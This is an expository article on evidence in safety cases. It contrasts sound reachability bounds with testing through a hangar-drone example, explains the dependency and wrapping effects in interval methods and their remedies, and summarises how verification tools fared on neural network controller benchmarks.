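# Conservative bounds and empirical testing as evidence in AI safety cases

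## Safety cases and the two errors evidence can make

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system usually writes it, and a regulator or independent assessor examines it. Safety cases have long been used in British nuclear power, on the railways and on offshore oil platforms, and some developers of large AI models now write them too. The evidence can include mathematical bounds, which cover every behaviour that a model of the system allows, and test runs, in which engineers operate or simulate the system and record what happens. Bounds often fail to clear safe systems, while tests can pass systems that fail only rarely, so an assessor has to know how far an argument can rely on each.

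*A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that link them. A claim states a property of the system or one of its parts, for instance that a shutdown signal reaches the pumps within half a second. Evidence may be an established fact, an assumption, or a smaller claim with its own supporting case, so real safety cases grow into hierarchies. Bishop and Bloomfield call an argument deterministic if it applies fixed rules and ends in true or false, as a formal proof or an exhaustive test of a circuit's logic does. A probabilistic argument ends in a number, such as a mean time to failure. They also allow qualitative arguments, about staff skills or compliance with a quality standard, which bear on the claim only indirectly. Two independent arguments make a claim more robust because it can survive a flaw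 in one of them.

Rushby (2010), in *Formalism in Safety Cases*, works through a small example from Michael Holloway, whose top claim is that a control system is acceptably safe. The hazard analysis lists three hazards. Formal verification, meaning mathematical proof about a model of the design, eliminates one of them. Another could be catastrophic and is tolerable only if its probability is one in a million per year or less. A fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an undesired event to the combinations of failures that could produce it, supports that figure. Even this simple case therefore claims both that one hazard cannot occur and that another is very unlikely, and the two claims need different evidence.

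### Where the practice comes from

The legal duty to write a safety case began in British nuclear power. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reports that the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 led to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, revised in 1965, which introduced licences and the requirement for a safety case. Railway safety case regulations came in 1994, while the government was privatising the network, after public inquiries into the King's Cross underground fire of 1987 and the Clapham accident of 1988. In aviation, safety cases are part of the approval of ground-based services such as air traffic management. Aircraft certification does not require them, yet aircraft have an extremely low accident rate. *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026) dates the original concept to Lord Cullen's report on the Piper Alpha oil platform,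 where 167 people died in 1988, but the nuclear requirement is more than two decades older than that report.

Industries took up the format because it seemed better to write the reasoning down than to leave it implicit. Sujan and colleagues found little evidence beyond case studies and anecdotes that regulation by safety case works better than regulation without it. Safety cases can also take a lot of work. Bishop and Bloomfield report that assessing the software of a reactor protection system at Darlington, in Canada, took around 50 person-years, probably more than writing the software had taken.

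### A drone that must stay below ten metres

Suppose a drone works in an open-sided hangar whose roof beams hang at 10 m. Its specification, the precise statement of what it must or must not do, is that its altitude stays below 10 m throughout every permitted flight. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with a similar specification. A neural network steers a simulated quadrotor with twelve state variables, and the quadrotor has to settle at an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and remain there within a five-second horizon.

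A run is one flight of the hangar drone from one starting position through one sequence of winds. The reachable set contains every state the drone can get into from its permitted starting states and inputs, counting the wind as an input. Suppose the highest point in this set is 9.2 m. The drone is safe, but nobody knows the figure, because there are too many combinations of start and wind to try them all and an exact calculation is rarely practical.

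Engineers can often compute an over-approximation, which is a set that contains the whole reachable set and usually more. The surplus grows as the calculation steps forward in time. Suppose the over-approximation for the drone reaches up to 11.5 m. The method used to compute it is sound, which means that it never declares a specification satisfied when some run of the analysed model violates it. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) sets out the logic for neural networks, and the same logic applies here. The reachable set R lies inside the over-approximation R̃ by construction. If R̃ lies inside Y, the set of states that the specification allows, then R does too, and the specification holds. If part of R̃ lies outside Y, the result is inconclusive, because that part may contain no reachable states.

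The drone stays within its 10 m limit, and the bound of 11.5 m exceeds that limit only because of the surplus. The bound therefore fails to establish the limit, and an engineer who relies on it gets a false alarm, which is a warning, or a failure to prove safety, about a system that satisfies its specification. A colleague who runs a set of test flights sees a peak of 9.0 m and correctly passes the drone.

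If the true maximum were instead 10.3 m, reached only in one rare gust, the over-approximation would still give a maximum of 11.5 m, because it already included that gust. The test flights would still peak at 9.0 m, because the gust occurred in none of them. The colleague would pass the drone again, but this time the result would be a missed failure, which is a real violation that the method did not find.

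| True maximum | Guaranteed bound of 11.5 m | Test flights peaking at 9.0 m |
|---|---|---|
| 9.2 m (safe) | No proof of safety: false alarm | Pass: correct |
| 10.3 m (unsafe) | No proof of safety: justified warning | Pass: missed failure |

The evidence is the same in both rows, so an engineer who has only the figures 11.5 and 9.0 cannot tell which drone they have. The flights show that the true maximum is at least 9.0 m, the bound shows that it is at most 11.5 m, and the limit is between the two. The engineer also cannot subtract a customary margin from the bound because, as *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) points out, the distance from the over-approximation to the exact set remains unknown.

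Either method could have shown whether the drone was safe. A tighter bound of 9.8 m would have shown that it was, and a single flight to 10.1 m would have shown that it wasn't. Any sound bound below the limit is conclusive, as is any test result above it. The two errors come from treating the other outcomes, a bound above the limit or a test result below it, as conclusive too.

### Verdicts, and some treacherous words

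Verification tools therefore give one of three verdicts. "Verified" means that the tool proved the specification, "falsified" that it found a violation, and "unknown" that it did neither. On most of the benchmarks in the report by Sasaki and colleagues, CORA, a reachability tool from the Technical University of Munich, first simulates random runs. If a run breaks the specification, CORA recomputes it with guaranteed bounds, because "simulations are not sound", and returns "falsified" if this confirms the violation. Otherwise, CORA attempts a proof. For the hangar drone, with its bound of 11.5 m and its uneventful flights, the verdict would be "unknown" in both versions of the story.

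Conventions differ on when a solver may report a violation. In the scheme of Liu and colleagues, a solver may return "violated" merely because its over-approximation extends beyond the permitted set, even though the property holds. The annual competition for neural network verifiers is stricter. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if the tool produces a valid counterexample, an input that breaks the specification. The competition awards 10 points for correctly reporting that a property holds or is violated, gives none for "unknown", and deducts 150 for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A tool needs fifteen correct answers to offset one wrong one, so "unknown" is a much better answer when the result is in doubt.

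A method is complete if it proves every true specification. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines an algorithm as sound and complete if every property it accepts is true and it accepts every true property. Such a method would make neither of the drone's two errors, at least within the model it analyses. Liu and colleagues survey several such methods for neural networks, along with others that give up completeness, and so accept false alarms, to run faster.

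"False alarm" and "missed failure" are clearer names for the two errors than "false positive" and "false negative", which the literature uses in opposite senses. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) counts the undesired event as the positive, so a false alarm is a false positive. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of neural networks, counts a certified property as the positive. Soundness there means "no false positives", which in the survey's terms would be no false negatives.

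"Sound" has a second meaning. Under the standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, which Stroud quotes, an argument is sound only if it is valid and all its premises are true. An unsound argument can therefore use a sound method. For example, if the engineers' model leaves out the gust, a correct proof about the model may give a bound of 9.8 m even though the real drone hits the beams.

### How rare is rare

How often the gust blows affects the test results but not the bound. The operating distribution describes how often each input or situation occurs in real use. The failure probability is the chance that one run drawn from that distribution violates the specification. If the gust comes once in 10,000 flights and always lifts the drone past 10 m, and nothing else does, the failure probability is 0.0001. A series of 100 test flights would then have about a 99% chance of missing the gust.

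Rushby gives software a failure probability even though a program does the same thing every time in the same circumstances. His reason is that a fault always causes failure once circumstances activate it, but those circumstances have a probability of occurring. Some faults show up on almost any input, and others need a very unusual combination of circumstances. This is also why he asks testers to select cases with exactly the probabilities of real operation. A hundred flights on calm mornings sample a different distribution, in which the gust may not occur at all, so they measure the failure probability of a drone that flies only on calm mornings.

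If one flight in 10,000 reaches 10 m, the drone does not always meet its specification of staying below that height, but it is still true that fewer than one flight in 1,000 breaks the specification. An assessor might accept that weaker claim for a single drone in an empty hangar. A fleet that makes 10,000 flights a day, however, would hit the beams about once a day.

### What each kind of evidence establishes

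*Science of Safe AI* (2025) is the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania organised for the US National Science Foundation in February 2025. It distinguishes worst-case guarantees, probabilistic guarantees, and testing and falsification. Falsification is a directed search for an input that makes the system violate its specification. To show the differences in logical form, let X be the set of permitted starting states and inputs, and let D be the distribution over them in operation.

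- A proof establishes: for every x in X, the run of the model from x satisfies the specification.
- A statistical result supports: if x comes from D, the probability of a violation is below p, with a stated confidence.
- An unsuccessful search establishes: none of the inputs x₁, …, xₙ that the search tried produced a violation.

The proof does not use D, so it must cover a gust that blows once a century as well as the daily breeze. This makes the guarantee strong but hard to get. The workshop report gives two obstacles: verification tools do not scale well to large systems, and people must state their assumptions about the environment before they can prove anything.

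The statistical result limits how often violations occur but does not rule them out. People often confuse its two qualifications: the probability p, which concerns the drone, and the confidence, which concerns the sampling. At 95 percent confidence, the procedure would produce a false limit at most one time in twenty. The workshop participants considered such guarantees more feasible for complex systems and better suited to uncertain environments. They also warned that the methods can miss rare events and that the assumed distribution may not hold in practice.

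The third statement is much weaker than it looks. A search picks inputs that seem likely to cause trouble, not in proportion to how often they occur, so the number of attempts that found nothing can't be converted into a failure probability. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks. A search may also find nothing because the violation is well hidden. *SoundnessBench* (2024) explains that when one verifier reports a proof and no other tool can find a counterexample, people checking the verifier have no ready way to tell whether the proof is right. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the team behind the verifier α,β-CROWN therefore supplied test problems that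 all contain a violation, some of them designed to make it hard for standard search methods to find. On those problems, a search that finds nothing is no evidence of safety, and a claim of proof probably means the verifier has a bug.

If a search does find a valid counterexample, that one case shows that the model violates its specification, and this conclusion doesn't depend on a distribution or a confidence level. The workshop report describes falsification as valuable because it can find rare scenarios that lead to critical violations.

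In Holloway's control system, therefore, uneventful test runs could show that the first hazard is impossible only if they covered every possible run. The claim that the catastrophic hazard has at most a one in a million chance of occurring per year needs either a probability or a proof that the event cannot occur. A search that found nothing would not by itself establish either claim, however long it ran.

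## How guaranteed bounds are computed and why they grow

The hangar drone's guaranteed bound of 11.5 m was 2.3 m above the safe version's true maximum. Software cannot follow infinitely many flights one at a time, so it works with sets of states. When the exact set becomes too complicated to store, the software substitutes a larger set with a simpler shape. The next step of the calculation then has to cover flights that cannot happen, which raises the bound.

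### Interval arithmetic

The simplest set of this kind is an interval, the range between a lower and an upper limit. Interval arithmetic applies the ordinary operations to whole ranges:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- [a, b] × [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd
- [a, b] ÷ [c, d] = [a, b] × [1/d, 1/c], provided that [c, d] does not contain 0

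Suppose a drone hovers at an altitude between 3 and 4 m and then climbs for three seconds at a constant speed between 1 and 2 m/s. The climb adds 3 × [1, 2] = [3, 6] m, so the final altitude lies in [3, 4] + [3, 6] = [6, 10] m. If the starting altitude and the speed vary independently, this is the exact range. Computers store a limited number of digits, so to keep the bounds guaranteed, software must round every lower limit down and every upper limit up.

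Real speeds change continuously, so the software must also bound the speed within each time step. Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005), in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs*, describe the two-stage method of Ramon Moore, who pioneered this use of intervals in the 1960s. Suppose a gust gives the drone an upward speed v between 0 and 1 m/s, drag slows it according to v′ = −v, and the time step is 0.1 s.

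1. The software guesses a range for the speed during the whole step, say [−0.2, 1.1]. Within that range the speed changes at a rate in [−1.1, 0.2], so in up to 0.1 s it changes by an amount in [−0.11, 0.02]. A drone that starts in [0, 1] therefore stays in [−0.11, 1.02]. This range lies inside the guess, and a fixed-point theorem then guarantees that no solution leaves it.
2. Taylor's theorem gives the speed at the end of the step as v₀ − 0.1v₀ + 0.005v(τ), where v₀ is the starting speed and τ is some unknown moment within the step. The range from stage 1 covers v(τ). Since v₀ − 0.1v₀ = 0.9v₀, the final speed lies in [0, 0.9] + 0.005 × [−0.11, 1.02], which is about [−0.001, 0.906].

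The exact answer is [0, 0.905], so the bound is very tight. The software then uses the bound as the starting range for the next step.

### The dependency problem

The good result depended on writing 0.9v₀ instead of v₀ − 0.1v₀. If the software evaluates the longer expression term by term, it gets [0, 1] − [0, 0.1] = [−0.1, 1], and the final bound becomes about [−0.101, 1.006]. The bound has grown even though the range of possible speeds has shrunk. Neher and colleagues point out that the bounds always widen from step to step in Moore's direct method, which adds the terms in this way.

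The cause is the dependency problem: interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as if it could take a different value. For example, x − x is always zero, but with x in [0, 1], the subtraction rule gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1].

It also affects the climbing drone if an autopilot sets the speed. Suppose the autopilot climbs at 5 − h metres per second from a starting altitude of h metres, so a lower start means a faster climb. The speed still lies in [1, 2], and interval arithmetic still gives a final altitude in [6, 10], which does not prove that the drone stays below 10 m. But the final altitude is h + 3(5 − h) = 15 − 2h, which lies between 7 and 9 m. The drone could reach 10 m only by combining the highest start with the fastest climb, which the autopilot never does.

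Interval arithmetic gives the exact range of a continuous formula in which each variable occurs only once. Neher and colleagues illustrate this with x/(1 + x) for x in [1, 2]. Direct evaluation gives [1/3, 1], but the equivalent formula 1 − 1/(1 + x), where x occurs once, gives the true range, [1/2, 2/3]. Most long formulas cannot be rewritten so that each variable occurs only once.

### The wrapping effect

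A bound can grow even when every variable occurs only once in each formula. Take a square with opposite corners at (0, 0) and (√2, √2) and turn it clockwise by 45 degrees about the origin. The new coordinates are (x + y)/√2 and (y − x)/√2. Each formula contains x and y once, so interval arithmetic gives the exact range of each coordinate, [0, 2] and [−1, 1]. But the turned square stands on one corner, so the box with these ranges has twice its area. The box includes points such as (0, 1), whose coordinates are each possible but cannot occur together.

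If the software now turns the box and encloses the result in another upright box, the side grows by √2 again. After ten turns it has grown by a factor of (√2)¹⁰ = 32, while the real square is still its original size. This growth is called the wrapping effect, and Moore first observed it in 1965, according to Neher and colleagues. His classic example is a small square of starting points that circles the origin. The same motion occurs in anything that oscillates. When a drone bobs about its target altitude, for example, its height and vertical speed trace a loop, and a set of such states turns as it moves around that loop.

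A natural remedy would be to take smaller steps, since a slightly turned square fits its new box better. To see why this fails, take a square centred on the origin that extends a distance r in each direction, and turn it by an angle θ of at most 90 degrees. The first coordinate of a turned point is x cos θ + y sin θ, which is largest when x = y = r. The new box therefore extends r(cos θ + sin θ), and by symmetry the other coordinate gives the same result. For a full turn in n steps, θ = 2π/n, and the box grows by a factor of

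F(n) = (cos(2π/n) + sin(2π/n))ⁿ.

Because (cos θ + sin θ)² = 1 + sin 2θ, the logarithm of F(n) is (n/2) ln(1 + sin(4π/n)). For large n, sin(4π/n) is close to 4π/n, and ln(1 + x) is close to x when x is small, so the logarithm of F(n) tends to (n/2)(4π/n) = 2π. F(n) therefore tends to e^(2π), or about 535.

| Steps in one full turn | Angle per step | Growth of the box |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1 |
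| 8 | 45° | 16 |
| 16 | 22.5° | 72 |
| 36 | 10° | 199 |
| 100 | 3.6° | 366 |
| 1,000 | 0.36° | 515 |
| Limit | | 535 |

Halving the step roughly halves the surplus that each box adds, but it also doubles the number of boxes, and the surpluses compound. After a second full turn, the growth factor approaches 287,000. Taking four steps per turn adds no surplus, because a square turned by 90 degrees fits an upright box exactly. This doesn't help much in practice, since most sets have no such angle and long steps make the error term in Taylor's theorem larger.

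### Growth in systems that settle down

*Taylor forms* (Neumaier, 2002) generalizes the rotating-square example. If a system multiplies its state by a matrix A at each step, the widths of a box enclosing the state are multiplied by |A|, which is A with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The long-run growth factor per step is the matrix's spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. For a rotation by an angle α between 0 and 90 degrees, the spectral radius is 1 for A but cos α + sin α for |A|.

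Guaranteed bounds can be far wider than the range of the actual outputs. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) describes a digital filter in which each output is 1.8 times the previous output, minus 0.9 times the one before that, plus a contribution from an input signal between 9.95 and 10.05. The outputs settle near 14, but interval arithmetic gives bounds with a width of 0.1 for the first uncertain output, 117 for the tenth, 10³³ for the hundredth and more than 10¹⁷⁰ for the five-hundredth.

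In the real filter, the term with −0.9 partly cancels the one with 1.8. The software treats the two earlier outputs as independent, so when it computes widths it adds the terms' magnitudes instead. The spectral radius of A is about 0.95, so real disturbances die away. The width of the box depends on |A|, whose spectral radius is about 2.2, so the box more than doubles at each step. An engineer who saw only the bound would have no reason to think that the filter was stable.

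Lohner (2001), in *On the Ubiquity of the Wrapping Effect*, argues that the problem extends well beyond differential equations, where Moore found it, and warns that the enclosures may "explode" exponentially. Revol lists some of Lohner's other cases, including solving triangular systems of linear equations and automatic differentiation, a technique for computing derivatives. The problem can affect any long calculation that repeatedly encloses its intermediate results in boxes.

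### Sets that fit better

Boxes need little memory and computing time, since 2d numbers are enough to describe a box in d dimensions. The remedies for wrapping use more of both to compute a set that can follow the true one more closely.

The software can store a box together with a matrix that describes how the box lies in space. In the parallelepiped method, the matrix follows the motion exactly, so a rotating square is enclosed by a square that rotates with it, and only small errors need enclosing. Nedialkov, Jackson and Neher (2016) explain in *On the Blunting Method in Verified Integration of ODEs* that the method suits pure rotations but tends to break down for other motions. If the motion also shears the set, the parallelepiped becomes a thin sliver, and enclosing even a small error takes a lot of extra space.

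Lohner's QR method avoids slivers by keeping the axes at right angles. At each step it encloses the parallelepiped in a rotated rectangular box whose longest edge lies along the parallelepiped's longest edge. The box fits less tightly, but the method is more stable. Nedialkov and Jackson (2001) report in *Some Recent Advances in Validated Methods for IVP's for ODE's* that for linear systems whose eigenvalues have distinct magnitudes, the resulting error bound is not much larger than that of the corresponding ordinary numerical method, which gives no guarantee. According to Revol, n steps in d dimensions take on the order of nd³ operations, so high-dimensional systems require a lot of computation. Nedialkov and colleagues call the QR method the most successful general scheme so far, but they also cite an example by Wolfgang Kühn on which it fails badly.

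A linear motion turns an ellipsoid into another ellipsoid, so a pure rotation causes no wrapping. An ellipsoid in d dimensions takes about d²/2 numbers to store. But the sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, so the software has to enlarge the set whenever it adds a disturbance such as wind. Converting an ellipsoid back to a box also loses accuracy. *Lagrangian Reachability* (2017) reports that a box drawn along the ellipsoid's own axes was much tighter than one along the standard axes, which its algorithm used at the time.

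Affine arithmetic handles dependency by representing each source of uncertainty with a named symbol that ranges from −1 to 1. A number x in [0, 1] becomes 0.5 + 0.5ε₁. Subtracting x from itself gives exactly zero because both copies contain the same ε₁. Several quantities that share symbols describe a zonotope, a convex shape whose opposite sides are parallel, such as a regular hexagon. Software can compute linear transformations and sums of zonotopes exactly, so it can turn the rotating square, which needs two symbols, any number of times without the bound growing.

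Multiplication is harder. The square of x = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ is 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₁², and the last term doesn't fit the format. Since ε₁² lies in [0, 1], the software replaces that term with 0.125 + 0.125ε₂, where ε₂ is a new symbol. The result for x² is 0.375 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.125ε₂, whose range of [−0.25, 1] is wider than the [0, 1] from plain intervals. But for x² − x, the ε₁ terms cancel and leave −0.125 + 0.125ε₂, whose range, [−0.25, 0], is exact. Plain intervals give [−1, 1].

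The calculation keeps adding new symbols, so the software eventually has to enclose the zonotope in one with fewer symbols. Each such enclosure brings back a little wrapping. Kühn developed zonotope methods for moving systems in the late 1990s, and Neumaier judged them the most promising remedy available.

A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting values plus an interval that contains the remaining error. For eˣ with x between −ln 2 and ln 2, Neher and colleagues give 1 + x + x²/2 + [−0.112, 0.112]. The polynomial can describe curved and even crescent-shaped sets, which no box, ellipsoid or zonotope can fit closely. Neumaier reports that Kyoko Makino compared her Taylor model program with AWA, a program based on Lohner's method, on the orbit of an asteroid. AWA overestimated about 1,000 times as much per revolution and completed only about three revolutions, but Makino's program took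 about 60 times as much computing time.

The number of coefficients rises quickly with the number of variables and the degree of the polynomial. The quadrotor benchmark, for example, has twelve state variables, so each variable's polynomial in the starting values has up to 455 coefficients at degree 3 and up to 18,564 at degree 6.

Developers of the method claimed a "practical elimination of the wrapping effect", which Neumaier called unfounded. The error interval is itself a box, so it wraps like any other box. In one of his examples, real deviations double at each step, while the error interval of a plain Taylor model grows tenfold. The asteroid results depended on an extra technique that absorbs the error interval into the polynomial. Neher and colleagues show that this technique resembles the parallelepiped method and shares its weakness. They also show that a later refinement, preconditioning,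 serves the same purpose as Lohner's QR step.

**Polynomial zonotopes** extend zonotopes by allowing products and powers of the symbols. The term 0.25ε₁² from the squaring example can then stay as it is, so x² keeps its exact range of [0, 1] and the set can be curved. The software has to store more terms, and when there are too many, it must again replace some with an enclosure. Checking a limit also becomes harder. A simple sum gives the highest point of a zonotope in any direction, but finding the highest value of a polynomial over a box is a hard optimisation problem, so software often computes another over-approximation instead.

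### Splitting the starting set

The software can also cut the starting set into pieces, bound each piece separately and combine the results. This works well against dependency. If x lies in [0, 1], cutting that range into ten equal parts narrows the computed bound on x − x from [−1, 1] to [−0.1, 0.1].

Splitting the starting box is much less effective against wrapping, because a small box that turns through a full circle in tiny steps grows about 535-fold, just as a large one does. To make each final box no wider than the original square, the software would have to cut each side of the square into about 535 parts, producing about 287,000 pieces. More dimensions make this worse. Cutting each of the quadrotor's twelve variables in half produces 4,096 pieces, and cutting each into ten produces a trillion.

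Zhang and Yap (2026), in *Covers for Initial Value Problem*, use splitting to control the surplus. Their algorithm covers the set of final states with small boxes, and the user chooses in advance how far the boxes may extend beyond that set. The algorithm always finishes if every starting point has a unique solution over the whole period. Zhang and Yap note that earlier guaranteed methods are correct if they finish, but that their designers rarely addressed whether they do. They also reduce the problem by one dimension by covering only the boundary of the final set and then filling in the interior. On a predator-prey model, this was much faster, even though they asked for boxes ten times as accurate.

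### Bounds for neural networks

A neural network is a long formula in which the same inputs occur many times, so its bounds suffer from the same problems. Many networks use the function ReLU(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Consider a network with one input and two such neurons:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x in [−1, 1].

The output is the absolute value of x, so its true maximum is 1. Interval arithmetic gives each neuron the range [0, 1] and the sum the range [0, 2]. The output cannot reach 2, because x would have to be 1 and −1 at once.

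In larger networks the surplus compounds from layer to layer. If a layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W, the box grows according to |W|, as the filter's did according to |A|. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) reports that in networks trained in the usual way, interval widths increase exponentially with the number of layers, and identifies this as the wrapping effect. It also notes that training methods based on these crude bounds have nevertheless given the best results in practice. With these methods, developers train the network to have narrow intervals, so intervals work fairly well on the finished network. This does not help an assessor who has to check a network someone else has already trained.

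**Linear relaxation.** A tighter method is to enclose each neuron between two straight lines. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

In the small network, the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 for the first neuron and (−x + 1)/2 for the second. Adding them cancels the x terms and gives y ≤ 1, which is the true maximum. CROWN, a 2018 method that the verifier α,β-CROWN builds on, uses the same idea. It substitutes such lines backwards through the layers until the output is bounded by a linear formula in the original inputs, whose highest value over a box is easy to find.

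Linear relaxation is not always exact. Suppose a network subtracts two identical neurons, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), again with x in [−1, 1]. The true output is 0. The upper line for the first copy and the lower line for the second give y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx. The best choice, α = 0.5, gives y ≤ 0.5, while interval bounds give y ≤ 1. Choosing α = 0 or α = 1 would also give y ≤ 1, so newer tools search for a good value of α for each neuron.

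**Branch and bound** removes the remaining error by splitting the input range at 0. ReLU(x) is x on [0, 1] and 0 on [−1, 0], so on either half both copies are the same straight line and their difference is exactly 0. In the earlier network, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the same split leaves y = x on one half and y = −x on the other, so even plain intervals give the true maximum of 1.

Branch and bound applies such splits systematically:

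1. Compute a bound for the whole input set. If it meets the specification, return "verified".
2. Otherwise, try some inputs. If one of them violates the specification, return "falsified".
3. Split the set in two, either by cutting the range of an input or by treating the two cases of a neuron, positive and negative, separately.
4. Bound each part, discard those that meet the specification and split the rest again.
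5. Return "verified" when no parts remain, or "unknown" when time runs out.

For a ReLU network, splitting on neurons must end. Once every neuron is fixed as active or inactive, the network is linear on that part, and a standard optimisation routine finds its exact maximum. The method is therefore complete, at least in exact arithmetic and with unlimited time. Only neurons whose inputs can be either positive or negative need splitting, but 30 such neurons can produce about a billion parts. Good bounds let the tool discard most of these parts early.

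The amount of computation also depends on how close the system comes to its limit. Neumaier describes a cluster effect in branch and bound searches for the lowest value of a function. Near the lowest point, many small boxes remain because the bounds are not tight enough to eliminate them, and their number can grow exponentially with the dimension. A search for the highest value has the same difficulty. Proving that a drone stays within its height limit therefore takes far more computation if it peaks at 9.99 m than if it peaks at 9.2 m, although both drones meet the specification.

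### A controller in a feedback loop

A neural network controller repeatedly reads a system's state and chooses its next action. To bound the system's behavior, verification software starts with a set of states, bounds the actions the network could choose in those states, and then bounds the states those actions could lead to. The result becomes the starting set for the next control step, so any overestimate carries over into that step's calculation.

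Suppose x is the drone's distance in metres above its target altitude, negative if the drone is too low. At each control step the network chooses a correction u, and the new distance is x + u. The network computes

u = −½ReLU(x) + ½ReLU(−x),

which is the same as −x/2. The drone therefore halves its distance from the target at each step. If x starts in [−1, 1], it lies in [−0.5, 0.5] after one step, and after ten steps the range is only about 0.002 m wide.

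Interval arithmetic gives u the range [−0.5, 0.5], which is exact, but adding this to [−1, 1] gives [−1.5, 1.5], because the sum includes the impossible case of a drone that is 1 m too high and is corrected upward by half a metre. The range grows by half at each step instead of shrinking by half, and after ten steps it is about 115 m wide. If the controller acts ten times a second, ten steps take one second of flight.

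To prevent this, the software has to keep the relation between the action and the state that caused it. A tighter bound on the network's output alone would not have helped, because the bound on u was already exact. With linear relaxation and α = 0.5 in both neurons, the correction becomes u = −x/2 + e, where the error e lies between −0.25 and 0.25. The new distance is x/2 + e, which lies in [−0.75, 0.75]. The range shrinks by a quarter at each step and is about 0.11 m wide after ten steps. That is more than fifty times the true width, but it is enough to show that the drone settles. Choosing α = 1 for the lower lines gives the exact range of [−0.5, 0.5] after the first step.

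The error e also depends on how wide the set already is. If the set is narrow enough for a neuron's input to stay on one side of zero, that neuron adds no error. In a wider set, more neurons have inputs that could fall on either side of zero, and the gap between the two lines around each of them is larger, which makes the next set wider still. The software may therefore prove that a drone settles when it starts within 10 cm of its target, but lose all useful bounds for the same drone and controller when it starts within a metre.

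Splitting can keep the sets narrow, but repeating it at every control step takes a lot of computation. If the software cuts every set in two at each step and follows all the pieces separately, it has about 10¹⁵ pieces after 50 steps. Merging the pieces into a single box after each step avoids this, but the box also includes states outside the pieces, which loosens the bounds again.

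## What reachability tools have proved about neural network controllers

Every year, developers of reachability tools test them on a shared set of simulated machines controlled by neural networks. The results show how well the tools keep their bounds tight when each control step feeds into the next. Sasaki and colleagues report the 2026 round, in which four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, attempted 12 benchmarks on the same server. The organisers call it a friendly competition and do not rank the tools.

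Each benchmark consists of the machine's equations of motion, one or more trained networks, a box of starting states and a specification. The network reads the state at fixed intervals, from 0.02 to 1 second depending on the benchmark, and holds its output constant until the next reading. The networks are small, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Several benchmarks include more than one controller or starting condition, so there are 23 instances.

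| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping distance from a braking car | Verified, 3.2 s | Verified, 2.9 s | Verified, 0.5 s |
| Oscillating cart (3 controllers) | Verified, 2.4 to 9.0 s | Verified, 2.9 to 7.1 s | Verified, 0.1 to 66 s |
| Unicycle | Verified, 8.0 s | Verified, 10.5 s | Verified, 7.1 s |
| Single pendulum | Verified, 4.1 s | Verified, 0.6 s | Verified, 4.1 s |
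| Attitude control | Verified, 5.2 s | Verified, 3.2 s | Verified, 7.2 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust | Unknown, 5.6 s | Verified, 67 s | Verified, 825 s |
| Double pendulum, more robust | Falsified, 5.6 s | Falsified, 1.2 s | Falsified, 0.4 s |
| Airplane | Falsified, 6.8 s | Falsified, 6.1 s | Falsified, 1.9 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (8 cases) | 3 verified, 5 falsified | 3 verified, 5 falsified | 2 verified, 2 falsified |
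| Quadrotor | Verified, 33 s | Verified, 3,466 s | Unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | Unknown, 95 s | No result | Unknown |
| Navigation, standard controller | Verified, 412 s | Verified, 135 s | Not verified |
| Navigation, robust controller | Verified, 2.3 s | Verified, 22 s | Verified, 7.6 s |
| Pole on a cart | Verified for a smaller starting set, 227 s | Unknown, 6.5 s | No result |

The fourth tool, immrax, gave results for six instances. It proved the car's safe distance in 0.12 seconds, faster than any other tool. But it models the network as reacting continuously instead of at intervals, so it analyses slightly different systems. It also falsified the single pendulum instance, which the other tools verified. The competition report is inconsistent about immrax's result on attitude control, since its table records a violation but its text reports a proof.

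Every falsification in the table took less than seven seconds. To find a violation, a tool can start from a single point, so the set of states it has to follow stays tiny. JuliaReach started from the highest corner of each system's starting box and found a violation within 7 control steps for the airplane and 18 for the more robust double pendulum. The proofs have to cover the whole box, and they took between a thousandth of a second and almost an hour.

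Some of the "verified" entries cover less than the benchmark asks for. In the collision avoidance task, networks give a pilot advice such as "do not climb", and the aircraft must stay at least 100 feet above or below an intruder whichever permitted acceleration the pilot chooses. The tools replaced this free choice with a fixed rule, either always the middle acceleration or always the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. From a starting vertical speed of −22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the system under the first rule and falsified it under the second. The falsification also applies to the original task, because the pilot is free to make those choices, but the proof covers only a pilot who always chooses the middle acceleration.

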